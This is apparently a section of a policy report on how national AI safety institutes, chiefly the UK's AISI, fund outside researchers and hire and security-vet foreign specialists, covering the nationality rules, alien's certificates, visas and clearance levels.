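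UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. Although the fund was open to applicants worldwide, the successful projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

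The first round gave out about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 a project. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition of funders. The institute tests models from companies that help to pay for its grant programme. Reviewers independent of the institute's research sponsors assessed the full applications, but each funder could also score them by its own criteria. A company could therefore favour research that suits it, though there is no public evidence that any has.

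The grant terms favour quick results. The guidance recommended projects of four to six months, and the grants don't cover training because teams should already have the skills they need. Researchers own what they produce, but the project receives a free worldwide licence to use it. The agreement ends if a researcher moves to another university during the grant, which is awkward in a field where specialists change employers so often.

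Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor from the institute, who could then follow the project. The sponsor is the main protection against the typical failure of a research grant, in which a good result never reaches the people who test models, but this may not be enough. The sponsor and the researcher decide how often to talk, and laboratory visits are optional. The final report goes to the team that runs the fund, which checks whether the researcher has met the agreed aims. The guidance for applicants does not require anyone who tests models to read the report.

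A new way to detect deception in a model could therefore satisfy the fund and still be useless to a tester, perhaps because the code runs only on a small university model. The institute could ask for code that works with Inspect, its testing software, and have a named tester try it before the last payment. It already has some leverage, because it normally pays monthly in arrears against milestones.

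Grants are also easy to stop. In February 2026 the institute expected to open a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described the programme as closed and a similar one as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers abroad who had planned on a second round would have had to find other funding.

### Canada's research programme at CIFAR

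Canada divides its AI safety institute's research between projects that the government directs and a programme at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the institute launched, the government wanted CIFAR's programme to involve "Canadian and international experts", according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In practice, the programme has mostly paid people who already work in Canada. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for research on the social side of AI safety, required lead researchers to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university but did not require Canadian citizenship.

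Project leaders therefore need a post in Canada but not Canadian citizenship, so a Chinese professor in Toronto could lead a project. Researchers based abroad can still join, and three at Cornell University in the US are working on projects from that call (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

CIFAR's grants are much smaller than the Alignment Project's. Its first ten projects received C$100,000 each for a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The minister, Evan Solomon, presented the grants as an investment in "homegrown talent". The later call offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years and, unlike the Alignment Project, allowed spending on training. CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year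 of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Canada has used its grants partly to train a workforce at home, while the British fund has paid for results from teams that are already trained. The Canadian approach better addresses the concern that foreign expertise replaces domestic training, but it is less useful to an institute that needs a particular skill this year and can't find it in the country.

CIFAR's researchers have to submit written reports, give a short online presentation to the programme's research council and speak at an annual meeting. Experts in the field therefore see the results, but there is no guarantee that anyone at the government's institute will use them. The programme's independence also makes it harder for officials to ask for a tool they can use next month.

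The British and Canadian programmes share four projects, which joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. Each is to receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One will develop statistical tools for measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests to show. The British institute can learn from that work while the researcher, Bei Jiang, stays at the University of Alberta.

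Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto leads another of the four projects and is also working on one from CIFAR's later call. The EU panel has a Chinese member of the same name, almost certainly the same person. If so, Canada, the UK-led coalition and the EU all use some of Jin's time, but none of their AI institutes employs Jin. If each counted the specialists it had engaged, Jin would be counted three times, although the world's supply of specialists would be no larger.

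## Nationality rules, recruitment exceptions and visas

A foreign specialist may have to meet three separate requirements to take a civil service post at the UK's AI Security Institute. The nationality rules must allow the appointment, the institute must choose the person by a lawful process, and the person must have the right to work in the UK. For example, a Canadian in Toronto satisfies the nationality rules without any special arrangement but still needs a visa to work in London. Some posts also require security vetting.

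The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Nationality Rules* (2007), a guide for recruiters, told departments to check a successful candidate's nationality and then confirm separately that the candidate could legally work in the UK. An AISI advert for research scientists in April 2026 still made this distinction, inviting Commonwealth nationals to apply only if they already had the right to work.

### Who counts as an alien

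British law bars "aliens" from civil service jobs, with a few exceptions. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, which sets out the nationality rules as of August 2023, defines an alien as anyone who is not a British or Commonwealth citizen, an Irish citizen or a British protected person (a rare status left over from the empire). The bar rests on the Act of Settlement of 1700 and a statute of 1919.

Many foreign specialists therefore do not count as aliens. The bar does not apply to Canadians, Indians, Australians and Singaporeans, because their countries belong to the Commonwealth, but it does apply to Americans, Chinese, Israelis and Japanese. This distinction is much older than AI, and it is awkward for the institute because most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

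Brexit brought most Europeans under the civil service's nationality restrictions. In 2007 a national of any country in the European Economic Area (EEA) could take any civil service post that was not reserved for UK nationals. The amended *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* now exempts only "relevant Europeans", broadly those who have had the right to live in the UK since before the end of 2020. Most of them hold settled or pre-settled status under the EU Settlement Scheme, created for Europeans already living in the country. Some Turkish workers and some family members also qualify. A German who first moves to Britain in 2026 normally has no such status, so the Act treats her the same as an American.

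AISI's *Careers* page slightly overstates who is eligible for non-technical posts. It tells applicants that they can qualify through indefinite leave to remain, which is permission to live in the UK permanently. Under the Cabinet Office rules, that permission counts only if the person had it by the end of 2020 and was then eligible for the settlement scheme. An American who obtained it in 2024 is still an alien under the rules, and marriage to a British citizen does not normally change that. Someone with a second, eligible nationality can apply under that one, so a person who is both American and Irish can apply as an Irish citizen.

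Only UK nationals may hold reserved posts, so even foreigners who are not aliens are excluded. All posts in the three intelligence and security services are reserved. A minister can also reserve a post elsewhere if it involves intelligence or other information whose misuse might damage national security, and if the minister considers that the post needs special allegiance to the Crown. Some of the AI Security Institute's work could well meet the first condition. But AISI's *Workstream Lead*, a senior research post that required Security Clearance, was advertised as open to Irish and Commonwealth nationals, among others. The post was evidently not reserved, so requiring clearance does not by itself exclude foreigners.

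According to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules* page, about 75% of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and EEA nationals. The figure is probably old, because the page still describes those posts as open to all EEA nationals. There is no equivalent figure for the institute.

The 1955 Act also lets the government appoint and employ aliens abroad, in work that a minister considers suitable for them. Embassies and consulates use this exception mainly for local staff. It might in principle let the institute employ an American in San Francisco, where it announced an office, without the further permission that the same person would need in London.

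### Alien's certificates

An alien who falls outside these exceptions can still take a post in the UK under an alien's certificate, which lifts the nationality bar for a particular person or kind of work. Under the *Aliens' Employment Act 1955*, the minister can certify a named person only after finding either that no suitably qualified British candidate is available or that the alien has exceptional qualifications or experience for the job. To certify a kind of work, the minister must find that suitably qualified British people are not readily available or are too few.

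A researcher who had spent years attacking unreleased models at a leading AI company could probably pass the test of exceptional experience, even if a similarly experienced British colleague also wanted the job. A general certificate for safeguard researchers would be more convenient, because the institute could hire several people under it without making a new case for each. But it would have to be justified by a national shortage, and the published evidence of one is limited.

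The shortage test is open to some argument because the Act compares the alien with "British subjects", while the Cabinet Office's rules compare the alien with UK nationals. "British subjects" is probably the wider term. If it includes Commonwealth citizens, an available Canadian could defeat an application based on a shortage.

A certificate lasts for five years from the day the minister issues it, unless the minister revokes it sooner. Someone who joins in the fifth year of a general certificate therefore has at most a year before it needs replacing. The minister can issue a new one if the conditions still hold. The Cabinet Office rules make a recruit's appointment conditional for as long as it depends on a certificate. A recruit who becomes a British citizen can move to a permanent appointment.

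The 1955 Act required the Treasury to consent to each certificate. Under the current rules, the department issues the certificate with the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service, a title the prime minister holds. The Cabinet Office runs the nationality rules and, since July 2026, has also been the institute's department. It would therefore be applying for exceptions to rules it administers, which may speed up decisions but removes an outside check.

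Parliament provides another check, since every financial year it receives a list of the certificates in force and the number of aliens employed under them. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1955), a speaker explaining the Bill stressed the importance of Parliament "keeping a vigilant eye" on the system and presented the annual list and the five-year limit as the means of doing so. Each certificate was meant to be an exception that would need to be justified again.

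### How the institute hires people from almost any country

According to its careers page, the institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical roles follow the ordinary nationality rules. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, the open call from its cyber and autonomous systems team, also encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the standard requirements. Neither page explains how the institute can hire foreign nationals despite the bar on employing aliens.

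The June 2026 advert for AISI's *Chief Research Officer* gives the most detailed hint of an exception to the nationality requirements. It said that candidates who did not meet them might still be able to proceed through an "alternative appointment route", subject to approval and to any visa or residency conditions. It warned that this could delay the start date and that any offer would depend on the approvals.

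An alien's certificate would fit that description well, because it needs approval, takes time and is the obvious lawful route for employing an American as a civil servant in London. But the institute has not said publicly whether it relies on certificates. It may instead use secondments or contracts, under which someone else employs the specialist. The annual list to Parliament would be the best place to check, provided that it identifies the institute and not just its parent department.

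The two descriptions also fit different kinds of certificate. The promise to hire people of almost any nationality would make most sense if the institute already had a general certificate for technical work. The warning about approvals and delays seems to fit an application for one named person better, which would be natural for a post as senior as chief research officer.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is American, so hiring a foreign specialist has evidently been possible at least once, although he could hold another nationality or an immigration status that exempts him. A candidate with neither should find out which legal route the institute intends to use before resigning from another job.

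The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Nationality Rules privacy notice* allows officials to use candidates' personal data to issue certificates and to present it to both Houses of Parliament. The department usually keeps the data for seven years. Specialists whose home governments might disapprove of the job have reason to consider that their details could appear in a parliamentary paper.

### Appointments by exception

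An alien's certificate deals only with nationality, so the civil service must still normally choose the person through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt an appointment from this requirement. It can do so only if it is satisfied that the needs of the civil service justify the exemption, or that the exemption will let the civil service join a government employment scheme.

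The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments, highly specialist skills and the conversion of suitable temporary recruits to permanent staff. Departments can usually apply the temporary category themselves, but they always need the Commission's prior approval for appointments at or above Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2, a band for senior directors, and for anyone paid at least that band's minimum, whatever their grade. Technical specialists who manage nobody can therefore need approval because of their pay.

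Individual approval is slow for an institute that wants to make many such appointments. In 2024 the Civil Service Commission began testing class approvals with the institute. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to several appointments of a certain type before anybody knows who will fill them. The institute then finds candidates, holds technical and behavioural interviews, appoints those who pass, within the agreed limits, and reports back. A bulk approval instead covers a group of people whom the department has already named.

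The pilot began with a small number of posts. As the institute improved its processes and reporting, the Commission let it make more appointments this way, and later offered class approvals to other organisations. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said the work had not lowered standards. This is plausible because the interviews appear to be demanding, but the Commission was assessing its own pilot. It has not published how many candidates failed the interviews or compared these recruits with people hired through open competition.

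The main objection to hiring by exception is that good candidates never hear about the job. An institute that relies on its existing contacts will find more people like those it already has, and a qualified British researcher outside those contacts may lose a job to a foreigner without the chance to apply. An open call for expressions of interest reduces the problem because anyone can respond, but it does not guarantee that the institute will compare all the respondents.

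Appointments by exception drew wider criticism in 2024, and the Commission reviewed those that departments had made under their own powers in July and August that year. It was largely satisfied but made six recommendations, including stronger internal challenge and better tracking of when appointments end. When it checked again in December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The published summary does not single out the institute.

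The nationality rules still apply to an appointment by exception. If the institute hires an American without open competition, it still needs a certificate or another exemption from the bar on aliens. The two systems may also conflict, because the Cabinet Office's nationality rules require someone with a certificate to go through the normal recruitment procedures for the grade. An approved exception presumably satisfies this requirement, since the recruitment rules provide for exceptions, but the nationality rules don't state this.

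### The institute's entries in the published lists

The newest detailed figures come from the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025. The list contains 33 appointments across government, 15 of them at the institute, which appears under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. Six of the 15 are dated 24 October 2025, after the stated period ended. All 15 were temporary appointments approved for 24 months.

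| Work | Posts in the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Two research engineers, two software engineers, a lead research engineer, a software engineering lead and a software engineering manager | 7 |
| Research and data | Head of alignment, research lead, senior research scientist and data scientist | 4 |
| Testing, security and coordination | Head of testing, chief information security officer, technical programme manager and technical engagement lead | 4 |

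Nearly half the posts were in engineering, which matches the institute's job adverts. The other 18 entries in the list were secondments, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator for five to eight months. The institute was the only body using this route to hire its own temporary staff at that level.

The list of 15 entries leaves out people below the pay threshold, people whose names the government withheld for confidentiality, and people who accepted but never started, so it is not a full count of the institute's hires by exception. It also covers only part of the institute's history, and the Civil Service Commission has since published a further list for October 2025 to March 2026.

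The list also doesn't show how much foreign recruitment there was. It gives each person's name, job title and length of appointment, but not their nationality, which can't be reliably inferred from a name. According to a Home Office written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, departments check nationality when they recruit but don't have to keep the record, so the institute may not have a complete count. Even an exact count of certificates would leave out its Canadian, Indian and Australian staff, who don't need one.

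The 24-month limit matters more to a foreign recruit than to a British one. Both must then leave, win a permanent post or obtain an extension, which the Commission has to approve at this level. The foreign recruit may also have a visa and a certificate that expire on different dates. An American could hold a certificate valid for five years and still lose the job after two. The institute's first appointments in the list date from April 2025, so decisions about them will be due in about spring 2027.

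### Visa sponsorship

A foreigner who does not already have the right to work in the UK usually needs an employer with a sponsorship licence. The institute's public statements on sponsorship seem to conflict. Its careers page promises sponsorship for technical roles. But the April 2026 advert for research scientists, who are technical staff, said that DSIT (the institute's department at the time) could not sponsor anyone through that campaign. The department held a licence but could use it only for certain roles. The Workstream Lead advert, online in August 2026, said the same.

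Both adverts also gave the ordinary nationality list and mentioned no alternative route. An American who saw only the research scientist advert would reasonably have concluded that the institute could not hire her, although its website said it could hire almost anyone and sponsor the visa.

The adverts probably differ on nationality because the institute recruits through two channels. AISI's *Privacy policy* describes applications coming through either the institute's own recruitment platform or Civil Service Jobs, the government's general website. The adverts on the institute's platform are flexible about nationality, while most of those in the general civil service format apply the standard rules. The statement that a campaign "does not qualify" for sponsorship looks deliberate, though the adverts might just contain standard text that nobody adapted.

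The chief research officer advert did not fit this division. It followed the general civil service format and promised open competition, but it allowed for other nationalities and visa sponsorship. The institute can apparently make an exception for a post it considers important enough.

Some foreigners do not need sponsorship. The Global Talent visa, for leading or promising people in certain fields, does not tie its holder to an employer. A person may also have the right to work through a partner or long residence. These routes meet immigration requirements but do not exempt anyone from the nationality rules. A Canadian with a Global Talent visa can apply even for a job whose advert rules out sponsorship, but an American with the same visa is still an alien under the 1955 Act.

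### A Canadian, an American and a German

Three hypothetical candidates show how the rules combine. Each lives abroad, has one nationality and has no existing right to work in the UK. One is German, has never lived in Britain and has no status under the EU Settlement Scheme. All three are considering both a technical post as a research engineer and a non-technical post in pay policy.

| Candidate | Research engineer | Pay policy |
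|---|---|---|
| Canadian | Meets the nationality rules; needs a visa, which the institute may sponsor | Meets the nationality rules; needs a right to work from another source |
| American | Needs a certificate or another exemption, and a visa | Does not meet the nationality rules |
| German without settled status | Needs a certificate or another exemption, and a visa | Does not meet the nationality rules |

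The Canadian has the simplest path to the research post. The institute can appoint him through open competition or by exception, and the only permission he needs because he is foreign is a visa. He should apply through the institute's own website, because he would have no visa sponsor if he applied through an advert like the one for research scientists. Under the 2007 guidance, recruiters would have checked that he was still a Canadian citizen if he had also become an American one.

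The pay post is harder for him. An AISI advert for a pay and reward lead, online in July 2026, was open to Commonwealth nationals, so his nationality is no obstacle, but it offered no visa sponsorship. Living in Toronto with no visa, he could not take the job, but he could apply if his wife took a job in London and he came on a visa that allowed him to work.

The American research engineer needs all three permissions. Suppose she has led attacks on unreleased models at an AI company in San Francisco. That experience gives the institute a good argument for an individual certificate, and a class approval might let it hire her without open competition. She would also need a sponsored visa. Each approval takes time, and people in her field are used to starting quickly, so the institute would do well to start on the certificate and visa as soon as it decides to make an offer.

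She is unlikely to get a job in pay policy. The institute applies the ordinary nationality rules to non-technical roles, so she would normally be ineligible even if she already lived in London with her British husband. A minister could in theory issue a certificate, because the 1955 Act doesn't confine certificates to technical work, but the institute would struggle to argue that no British person could do the job.

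The German has the same difficulties as the American, although before Brexit her nationality would have been enough for both posts. But if she had lived in London in 2019 and kept pre-settled status, the bar on aliens would not apply to her and she would already have the right to work. A valid pending settlement application would also make her eligible for the time being. And if she had regularly worked in the UK while living in Germany since before the end of 2020, she might have protection as a frontier worker, meaning someone who works in one country and lives in another.

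### Rules in the United States, the EU and Singapore

The United States also restricts its civil service by nationality. President Ford's 1976 executive order reserves ordinary competitive posts for US citizens and nationals. An agency that can't find a qualified citizen may appoint a non-citizen, normally with permission from the government's personnel office. This resembles the shortage test for an alien's certificate, but the US rule has no general exemption for Canadians or other Commonwealth citizens. Congress's annual spending laws separately limit which non-citizens federal agencies may pay, with exemptions that have included nationals of some allied countries.

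The US standards agency, NIST, where the American AI centre began, can also bring in foreigners as guest researchers, who work beside its staff without becoming federal employees. The citizenship rule for the civil service therefore does not apply to them, although they still need a suitable visa and the agency's agreement. Like a secondment or a visiting post, the arrangement suits a German statistician with a university salary who wants to spend a year on testing methods, but not somebody the centre wants to put in charge of a team.

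The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, whose staff must normally be citizens of an EU member state, though the appointing authority can grant exceptions. Residence doesn't matter, so the German candidate would meet the rule even if she had lived in California for 20 years, while the Canadian and the American would each need an exception. A Norwegian counts towards the European quota on the office's scientific panel but would ordinarily be ineligible for a job in the office, because staff must be EU citizens.

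Singapore avoided much of the difficulty of hiring foreigners by designating a university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre's researchers work for the university, so civil service nationality rules do not prevent it from recruiting them abroad. Canadian, American and German candidates would all need a job offer and a work pass.

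## Security vetting and the work a newcomer may do

A foreign specialist with a lawful appointment and a visa can start work at a national AI institute, but in the UK, what they may see there depends on security vetting, the checks the government makes before it trusts someone with sensitive material. Vetting relies heavily on records of a person's life in Britain, and a specialist who has just arrived has almost none.

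### What each level checks and allows

Everyone who works for the UK government must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of pre-employment checks that does not count as a clearance. There are three main levels of vetting above it. The table is based on the UK government's guide *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024.

| Level | What the government checks | What it allows |
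|---|---|---|
| Baseline (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL material, which covers most government business; SECRET material only exceptionally and under supervision |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Also a security questionnaire, the employer's files, the full criminal record and MI5's records | Work near public figures or sites at risk of attack, or with information of value to terrorists |
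| Security Check (SC) | Also credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET material; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Also a full review of finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET material |

The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) could matter to an AI institute because a record of how a chatbot explained a nerve agent might be useful to a terrorist. Developed Vetting (DV) is far more intrusive than the other levels. Its interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, foreign travel and general political views, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a guide for applicants from UK Security Vetting, which carries out most of the checks.

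Individuals cannot apply for clearance without an employer to sponsor them. Under government policy, candidates should not need to hold clearance already, except for short, urgent posts. A foreign specialist who arrives without clearance is therefore not disadvantaged, provided they can obtain it in time.

### How many years of residence

The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), which current guidance still cites, explains that officials can only make meaningful checks on people who have lived in the UK long enough to leave records there. A search of British police and credit files on someone who arrived last month will find nothing, but that doesn't show the person has a clean record elsewhere.

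The Cabinet Office gave a range of three to ten years of UK residence, depending on the level of clearance. The Home Office tells its own recruits that they will usually need three years for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), five for a Security Check (SC) and ten for Developed Vetting (DV).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published different minimums for SC and DV clearance. Its careers page gives the usual minimum as two years for CTC and SC and ten for DV. An AISI advert for a programme manager asked for five years for SC and about ten for DV, while a job-board copy of another AISI advert lists two years for SC and around five for DV. *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, an open call from the institute's chemistry and biology team, sets the DV minimum at five of the last ten years, including 12 months in a row.

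Ten years of UK residence is the best figure to plan on for Developed Vetting (DV), and five for Security Check (SC) clearance unless the employer has named a shorter period for the post. Neither is a fixed legal minimum. The Cabinet Office stated that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, and that decision makers must consider what they can check and what information they have. Departments can reasonably reach different answers, which probably explains most of the variation in their residence requirements. Outsiders can't check this against the detailed rules because reading the current Personnel Security Standard requires a government sign-in, according to the Government Security Group's *Standards* page.

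The public guidance does not generally relax vetting requirements for people from allied countries. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) required non-British contractors on NATO work to have lived in the UK for five consecutive years, even if they came from another NATO country. Those rules don't cover civil servants, but they suggest that coming from an allied country is not a substitute for having lived in the UK.

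An ally's citizen may still benefit from discretion, since British officials can get reliable police records more easily from Canada than from a hostile state. The defence company Babcock tells applicants that a business case to UK Security Vetting may make up for missing years of UK residence, with overseas criminal record checks as extra evidence. But its examples are a university year abroad and military service overseas, and someone who has never lived in Britain would need a much larger exception.

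The same rules can catch a British engineer who comes home after five years in San Francisco.

### Vetting by post and vetting for a whole unit

The AI Security Institute requires vetting for only some roles. In its open call for cyber specialists, it asks for baseline checks, strongly prefers people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), and requires higher levels only by exception. The team they would join routinely tests models before release, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Someone without national security clearance can therefore apparently work on an unreleased model with serious hacking abilities.

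The Alan Turing Institute's Offensive Security Unit is much stricter. The unit studies how attackers could use AI and belongs to the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. The institute's advert for a researcher, which closed on 28 June 2026, required applicants to be eligible for DV. They had to state their current nationality, their nationality at birth and any others they held, along with the country, county and town where they were born. They also had to confirm that they had lived in the UK for the past ten years, or explain where else they had lived and why.

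The explanation leaves some room for people who have lived abroad. According to the advert, higher clearances also typically require five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or a NATO country. Taken literally, this would include residence in Turkey but not in Australia, which has a much closer intelligence relationship with Britain. The requirement is described for the defence programme's posts in general, so it does not guarantee that the vetting authorities will accept a candidate's residence abroad.

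In addition to vetting, the institute's defence and security partners in government carry out their own screening before appointment, and they can restrict a post because of a person's nationality, former nationalities, foreign connections or place of birth. A naturalised British citizen who has lived in London for 20 years might meet the residence requirement and still be ineligible for the work.

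The Turing Institute's researchers are not civil servants, so the bar on employing aliens doesn't apply to them. This makes the institute legally freer than AISI to hire foreigners, but in practice it has much less freedom to hire them for these posts. Its turn towards defence will probably make such posts more common.

The contrast depends more on the work than on the employer. AISI's chemistry and biology team has restrictions much like the Offensive Security Unit's. Its advert for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* reserved the post for UK nationals, including dual nationals, and required SC with the possibility of DV. The *Research Scientist* advert for the same team described DV as "largely restricted to UK nationals" and made an exception to the institute's usual openness to other nationalities. The Alan Turing Institute has advertised a software post that required eligibility only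 for SC.

A foreign biologist who reads that AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work should also check the hiring requirements of the specific team.

### The timing problem on a 24-month appointment

Suppose an American engineer who has never lived in Britain moves to London and joins AISI on 1 January 2027, on one of its 24-month appointments. If the institute expects two years of residence for SC, she will not have lived there long enough until 1 January 2029, when her appointment ends, so she will have spent all of it without clearance.

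The government's 2021 guidance put the average time for SC at one month, so a longer appointment would help only if it lasted well over two years. The table assumes she applies on the day she becomes eligible. The last row assumes that officials agree to rely on overseas records, accept her application after three months and take another three to decide.

| Residence expected for SC | Clearance arrives | Cleared work in a 24-month post | In a 36-month post | In a 60-month post |
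|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | After 25 months | None | 11 months | 35 months |
| Five years | After 61 months | None | None | None |
| Requirement relaxed | After 6 months | 18 months | 30 months | 54 months |

The ten-year expectation rules out DV in every case. The vetting itself typically took three to six months in 2021, so she would be cleared in 2037 at the earliest, when the model she came to test will be obsolete.

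A specialist who already lives in the country may not have to wait. A Canadian who has worked at an AI company's London office for six years can apply for SC as soon as AISI sponsors him, and has a reasonable case for DV under the chemistry and biology team's figure of five years' residence in ten. He would still be ineligible for that team's posts reserved for UK nationals.

### Ways to use the waiting time

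A longer appointment is the simplest remedy, but the table shows that a third year gives the American less than one year of cleared work, and none if the institute applies the five-year figure. Extending her appointment is worthwhile if she is useful throughout it. If she was hired mainly for classified work, the institute should have hired someone else or asked the vetting authorities about an exception before she moved.

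The UK government's *SC* guidance for applicants also allows officials to grant clearance with restrictions, or to schedule an interim review of a particular risk, usually 18 months to two years later. For example, an engineer with close family in a country of concern might receive clearance that bars her from work on that country. The guidance doesn't promise these options to people who have lived in the UK only briefly, but an institute can ask for either one.

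Faster administration would help less. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's former parent department, advertised for a vetting manager to work mainly with the institute and move its cases along quickly, according to a job-board copy of the advert, *National Security Vetting Manager*. A good manager can shorten a queue and spot a weak application early, but can't supply the years of British records that a newcomer lacks.

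Clearances held in allied countries are more likely to help officials on secondment than recruits from AI companies. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes the UK's reciprocal arrangements with other governments for protecting classified material, and national security authorities can confirm each other's clearances. An Australian official on secondment with a valid clearance could plausibly see shared material within weeks, but a researcher from an AI company in San Francisco probably has no clearance to confirm.

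Allies do not always accept each other's security clearances. A British clearance does not give its holder an equivalent American one, according to ClearanceJobs' *International Security Clearance* (2023), because the United States normally clears only its own citizens. It can give a foreigner a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access to particular classified information but is not a clearance. A British tester could therefore still need special permission after many years at the American AI centre, whereas an American in Britain becomes easier to clear as the years pass.

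Most recruits from abroad would do best to start with work that needs no clearance. The Cabinet Office allows conditional appointments while vetting is under way, subject to a risk assessment. Even for the baseline checks, the UK government (2024) requires employers to seek further assurance, such as proof of address, foreign references or police certificates, about anyone who has spent six months or more abroad in the last three years. The institute can ask for these documents before the person moves.

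### Dividing work into open, restricted and classified parts

An institute can employ uncleared specialists safely only if it knows which work they may do. A workable system divides the institute's work into three categories. "Restricted" here means confidential but not classified. This category matters greatly in AI because companies own so much of the sensitive material.

| Part | Typical work | Who can do it |
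|---|---|---|
| Open | Software for running tests, statistical methods, research on public models | Any employee, and outside researchers |
| Restricted | Tests of unreleased models, unpatched weaknesses, companies' confidential information | Named employees with baseline checks or CTC, depending on the danger |
| Classified | Intelligence on attackers' plans, secret scientific data, material from allied governments | Employees with SC or DV |

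Institutes should divide work between cleared and uncleared staff according to the information each task needs, not by project. In a cyber test, for example, an uncleared foreign engineer might build an imitation company network from public accounts of past attacks. A cleared colleague then compares the network with intelligence and asks for changes, such as adding a factory control system, without explaining why. The engineer runs the test on an unreleased model, and the cleared colleague judges what the score means for national security.

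Seniority alone should not give a specialist access to all sensitive information. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the ministry said in a reply about foreign nationals that its staff should receive sensitive information only if they have a genuine need to know it and have passed suitable checks. An institute can apply the same principle to companies' secrets by giving each tester access to one model at a time and recording what they copy.

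The limits on a newcomer's work can change during a project. People with only baseline checks are not allowed to take roles in which they could piece together a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, even from documents that each seem harmless. A result can also be more sensitive than the work that produced it. If an engineer finds that a model can disable a real type of power station, officials might classify the finding and leave her unable to read the final report on her own test. The institute should warn recruits about this before they accept the job.

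### What an uncleared expert cannot contribute

Dividing the work by clearance weakens it when the best-qualified person is uncleared. Suppose the engineer spends three months testing whether a model can break into office computers, while intelligence shows that a hostile group is attacking the software that installs updates on them. A cleared colleague can tell her to change the target. But the colleague may not recognise a technical detail in the intelligence report that would have changed her whole design, and the engineer can't ask about it because she doesn't know it exists.

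A written summary with the secrets removed can give uncleared specialists part of the information they miss. It works well for simple facts, such as which kind of system to test, but badly for judgements that depend on many small clues. Writing summaries also takes up the time of the few people who can read both the intelligence and the code. If one cleared engineer serves four uncleared ones, she may spend most of her week writing summaries for them.

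The problem is worst for a team leader, who can supervise the quality of a test without seeing the threat information but will struggle to decide which test to run first. The Alan Turing Institute seems to have reached this conclusion for its Offensive Security Unit, where it required DV eligibility for the team lead as well. An institute that wants a foreign specialist to lead a sensitive team could appoint a cleared deputy to set priorities, although the leader would then take orders from someone more junior on the most important question.

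Lack of clearance probably limits research on safeguards or alignment only slightly, because most of the skill comes from working with models. The case for requiring clearance is much stronger in biology, where a tester may need to know which obstacles actually stop people from making a weapon.

### Evidence on espionage and insiders

The public evidence consists more of warnings than of measured harm. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* describes a 2025 report from the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, with Megan Hughes as lead author. The report warned of espionage, theft of intellectual property and risky international collaborations in British AI research. AI is especially exposed because its data can be sensitive, its results can have both civilian and military uses, and outsiders may be able to reverse engineer a system.

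Hughes and her co-authors found that universities' understanding of the risks was inconsistent and that researchers had little incentive to follow government guidance. Their 13 recommendations included compulsory security training, clearer guidance on high-risk foreign partnerships and standard risk assessments before researchers publish. These measures address how researchers choose partners and handle results, and would apply equally to British and foreign researchers.

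This evidence is enough to justify precautions, but a testing institute can't use it to estimate how likely a foreign employee is to steal something, or whether a British employee is less likely to. Universities also publish most of their work, while an institute holds companies' unreleased models and lists of their weaknesses, so its secrets are probably more attractive to a spy and its controls ought to be tighter.

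Vetting gives limited protection against insiders because it records a person's situation at one moment. UK Security Vetting expects people with CTC or above to report a new partner, a change of nationality or involvement with the police, and DV holders also complete a security appraisal with their manager every year. Uncleared staff don't have these duties, even if they work on an unreleased model. An institute that relies on baseline checks for such work therefore needs its own safeguards, such as access logs, limits on copying and a second person's approval before anyone removes a file.

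### Is nationality a reasonable proxy for risk?

Nationality and place of birth are crude evidence of a person's loyalties. A researcher born in Tehran who left at the age of two may have no ties to Iran, while a citizen with large debts and a grievance against his manager could be a serious risk. Nobody can change where they were born. An institute that excluded people on that ground would lose a lot of talent, because the field draws researchers from all over the world, and foreign intelligence services could still recruit citizens.

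UK Security Vetting tells applicants that personal circumstances matter only if they make someone vulnerable to pressure or improper influence, or likely to breach security. Nationality and overseas connections prompt questions, particularly about countries with which Britain has difficult relations. However, UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* notes that relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals.

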